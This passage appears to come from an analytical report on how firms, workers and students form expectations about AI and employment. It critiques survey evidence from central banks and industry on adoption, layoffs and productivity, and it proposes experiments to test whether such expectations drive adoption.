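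Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are good forecasters, because the year-ahead forecasts in these panels line up with what the same firms later report. The match is only partial, since firms that expected 10 points more sales growth than others went on to grow by 4.9 points more on average, and for employment the figure was 4.7 points. These forecasts also covered total growth over one year, and executives who can predict that may be much worse at predicting how a new technology will affect employment over three years.

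*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter-term forecasts from nearly 750 finance chiefs surveyed around the end of 2025. Of these, 59% said their firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to spend something on it in 2026. The increase is partly due to the wording of the questions. Respondents answered yes or no for 2025 but gave a dollar amount for 2026, so a finance chief whose firm had a single cheap subscription might have answered "no" for 2025 and still entered a small sum for 2026.

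Firms that planned to invest in AI didn't usually plan to cut jobs. When the finance chiefs rated the importance of reasons for investing from 0 to 4, production efficiency scored 2.9 and lower labour costs scored 2.0. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

The same finance chiefs gave somewhat inconsistent answers about productivity. They estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their separate answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue may arrive late, because the answers for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%, the same as the finance chiefs' estimate for 2025. That is possible, but the 2026 figure is a forecast. If the same firms report a much smaller gain when the year is over, the better explanation will be that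 they overestimated how much AI was helping.

### What firms did later

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region about AI every August, which makes it possible to compare plans with later results. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), from the bank's research blog, gives the plans, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) gives the results a year later. For service firms that used AI or planned to, they were:

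| Because of AI, the firm would... | Expected in August 2025 for the next six months | Reported in August 2026 for the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lay off workers | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers | Nearly 25% | About 15% |
| Hire more workers | 10–15% | About 13% |
| Retrain workers | Nearly 50% | Just over a third |

Firms seem to have underestimated how soon they would use AI and overestimated how soon it would change their staffing. In August 2025, 40% of service firms used AI and 44% expected to be using it within six months. A year later, 61% did. One likely reason staffing changed more slowly than expected is that most firms with AI use it lightly. In the typical service firm with AI, only 17% of workers used it.

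The comparison is flawed, though, because the periods don't overlap. The plans covered roughly September 2025 to February 2026, while the results covered March to August 2026. A firm that laid people off in January as planned wouldn't have reported it in August. Also, about a third of the firms using AI in 2026 were new to it and may not have had time to change their staffing. The New York Fed could fix the first problem by asking about the past twelve months, and the second by following the same firms.

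Even so, large numbers of layoffs probably didn't go unseen, since expected layoffs had also mostly failed to happen the year before. About the same share of service firms expected layoffs in August 2024, but only 1% reported any in August 2025. In Britain, too, just 4% of AI-using firms in an official survey reported reducing their headcount, according to *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

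Firms in the area covered by the Richmond Fed did better at predicting adoption. *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* (Kosakow and Waddell, 2026) reports that 16% had automated tasks with AI by June 2024 and 45% expected to do so by 2026. In December 2025, about 40% were using AI to automate repetitive tasks, 56% used it somewhere in their operations, and 70% gave employees access to AI tools. Kosakow and Waddell call the forecast "generally accurate" but also say that firms exceeded it. Either can be right, depending on which of the three December figures we compare with the 45%. They caution that the question wording and the mix of firms had changed.

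### Strategies and results at professional firms

Thomson Reuters sells information and AI tools to lawyers, accountants and other professionals. It surveyed 1,816 of them in 62 countries in March and April 2026 for its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026). Like G2's interviews, the survey gives the company marketing material. In the report, the company argues that general-purpose AI isn't good enough for high-stakes work and promotes its own "Fiduciary-Grade AI" as the standard.

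The report's main finding is that 66% of professionals at organisations with a named AI strategy said AI was meeting or exceeding expectations, compared with 22% at organisations with no active strategy. Thomson Reuters concludes that simply having a strategy "produces materially better outcomes", but the evidence is correlational, and the same gap could appear even if strategies had no effect.

Suppose AI suits some organisations' work and not others'. Where it suits the work, 80% of professionals are satisfied with it, and elsewhere 10% are, with or without a strategy. Organisations where AI is useful are also more likely to write a strategy, so their staff make up 80% of the professionals with a strategy and 17% of those without:

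- With a strategy: (0.80 × 80%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 66%
- Without one: (0.17 × 80%) + (0.83 × 10%) = 22%

These shares are invented, and real strategies may well help. To find out how much, Thomson Reuters could follow organisations that had no strategy in 2026 and compare those that adopt one with similar organisations that don't.

Among professionals whose organisation had a strategy, 35% said that daily practice didn't match it. Of these, 43% blamed a lack of training and 30% said there was no shared understanding of the plan. Counting strategies will therefore overstate how prepared organisations are.

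The report also warns that 24% of professionals who feel they aren't getting the value they expect from AI are considering leaving within two years. More than nine in ten professionals feel they aren't getting that value, so there are few others to compare them with. In any profession, some people consider leaving for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Training, careers and courses

There is less evidence on how workers' expectations affect their choices. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 61% of professionals who wanted AI to transform their organisation used it several times a day, compared with 44% of everyone surveyed. But these professionals were stating a preference, not predicting how fast change would come, and their frequent use of AI may have led to that preference.

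Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) says that workers expect adoption to rise and still want training. A worker might want training because they expect rapid change, or because they already have a tool they can't use properly. Researchers could distinguish these reasons by asking each person for a dated forecast and checking six months later whether they had taken a course.

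US undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

Expectations about AI are a plausible cause. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, and has good reason to care what AI will be able to do by then. But the enrolment figures don't show students' reasons. Students may instead be reacting to how hard it is for graduates to get programming jobs today, whatever the cause. Some may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science that colleges classify elsewhere. Fewer foreign students may also be enrolling.

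A 12% fall in total enrolment could mean that existing students left, as well as that fewer new students joined. Imagine a department with four year groups of 100 students each. If everyone already enrolled stayed, a fall from 400 to 352 would mean that only 52 new students replaced the 100 who graduated, so new enrolments would have almost halved. If new enrolments fell by less than that, some existing students must have switched subjects or dropped out. Researchers should interview these students as well as applicants, because someone who abandons a degree halfway through has given up much more than someone who never started it.

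To test whether expectations about AI affect what students choose to study, a university could ask applicants how likely they think it is that AI will do most entry-level programming by 2030, and how easily they think this year's graduates are finding jobs. If the answer about AI predicted choice of course among applicants who gave the same answer about jobs, the evidence that expectations matter would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be proof, since applicants who never liked programming might also be quicker to believe that AI will take it over.

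### Experiments with timelines and messages

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes the most relevant experiment. In March 2024, the political scientists Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read nothing about timing.

Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang then compared the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, with the fourth group, and found that the forecast readers were more concerned in some respects. Hearing about the threat therefore had some effect, though the predicted date made little difference. Menon concludes that Americans' beliefs about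 automation are "stubborn".

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but not one much smaller. Suppose reading "2026" convinced only a quarter of the group, and being convinced raised support for retraining by 20 points. Average support across the whole group would rise by 5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Readers therefore need to know whether a message changed what people expected before they conclude that expectations don't matter. The result may also be out of date, since Americans have grown more worried about their jobs since 2024.

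Other experiments show that messages about AI can change policy views. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies among 2,142 Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and extinction had the least. Neither experiment varied what its messages said about how soon AI would arrive or whether anyone could stop it.

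No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that AI is inevitable, rather than that it isn't, changes how much influence they feel they have or whether they prepare. The correlational evidence is mixed. In the UCL survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want it developed quickly. But the Future of Life Institute found that very few Americans thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never be developed and that most still wanted strict regulation, so expecting a technology evidently doesn't stop people from wanting rules for it.

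A suitable experiment would vary the date and the degree of control separately:

| | Governments could prevent it | Governments couldn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Probably by 2030 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Probably by 2045 | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every group would read the same description of what the AI can do, so only the date and the possibility of control would differ. Participants would then give their own forecasts, to show whether the message had worked, and say how much influence they thought citizens had. Finally, the researchers could offer them a free place on a training course and count how many had taken it up a month later. To detect a five-point difference between the two columns, they would need about 1,600 people in each, or 3,200 in all.

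### Can expecting change help to cause it?

Some people argue that predicting inevitable change helps bring it about. If executives expect AI to take over junior work, they buy AI tools and hire fewer juniors. A few years later they have few experienced staff to promote, so they rely on AI even more. Investors who expect rapid progress pay for the data centres that make it possible. Students who expect AI to write software choose other subjects, and employers who then can't find programmers turn to AI.

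The argument is most convincing for adoption. Economists told Kevin Warsh, the US Federal Reserve chair, that companies set the pace of adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). If they are right, managers' beliefs could matter a great deal. The beliefs of thousands of customers and investors also affect how much money developers have to spend, though one company's beliefs can't make AI more capable.

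One counterargument is that expectations simply follow real progress. British executives expected larger job cuts at the end of 2025 than they had at the start of the year, but AI had improved in that time and the share of their firms using it had risen from 61% to 71%. Firms that don't use AI also give practical reasons. In the New York Fed's survey, about half of them said that it didn't suit their work and roughly a quarter said that it wasn't yet good enough. The layoffs that service firms expected in 2024 and 2025 mostly didn't happen, so expecting a change is not enough to produce it.

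People can even make a prediction false by acting on it. If too many students avoid computing because they expect few jobs, programmers may become scarce and well paid. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may retrain early enough to keep them.

Both sides could be partly right, because expectations can amplify real progress. Suppose that better AI raises adoption by 10 percentage points, and that every 10-point rise makes other firms expect more from AI and so adds another 3 points. The total is:

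10 + 3 + 0.9 + 0.27 + ... = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 14.3 points

Progress accounts for 10 of these points and expectations add 4.3. If the feedback were zero instead of 0.3, expectations would merely follow progress. If it were 1 or more, adoption would keep growing on belief alone until something else stopped it. The useful question is therefore how strong the feedback is, and researchers can't tell that from the fact that expectations and adoption rise together. They need cases where expectations change but the technology doesn't:

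| Test | If expectations drive adoption | If they only follow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Show randomly chosen firms what other firms expect from AI | These firms invest more and hire differently | No lasting difference |
| Compare firms that do the same work with the same tools but expect different things | The more expectant firms adopt AI sooner | They adopt it at about the same time |
| Follow a famous prediction that later proves wrong | Firms change course and many don't change back | Firms hardly react, or soon reverse |

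The first test is the most reliable, but it could miss much of the effect if researchers choose individual firms to see the forecast. When one insurer adopts AI because of a forecast, its competitors may copy it without having seen the forecast, so firms that saw it and firms that didn't will look alike. Showing the forecast to every firm in some randomly chosen industries, and to none in the others, would capture this effect.

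For the second test, researchers need to follow the same firms for years. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey every six months and add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The first three-year forecasts run to the end of 2028. The researchers will then be able to check whether the firms that expected the largest cuts made them, and whether similar firms that expected smaller cuts also made large ones.
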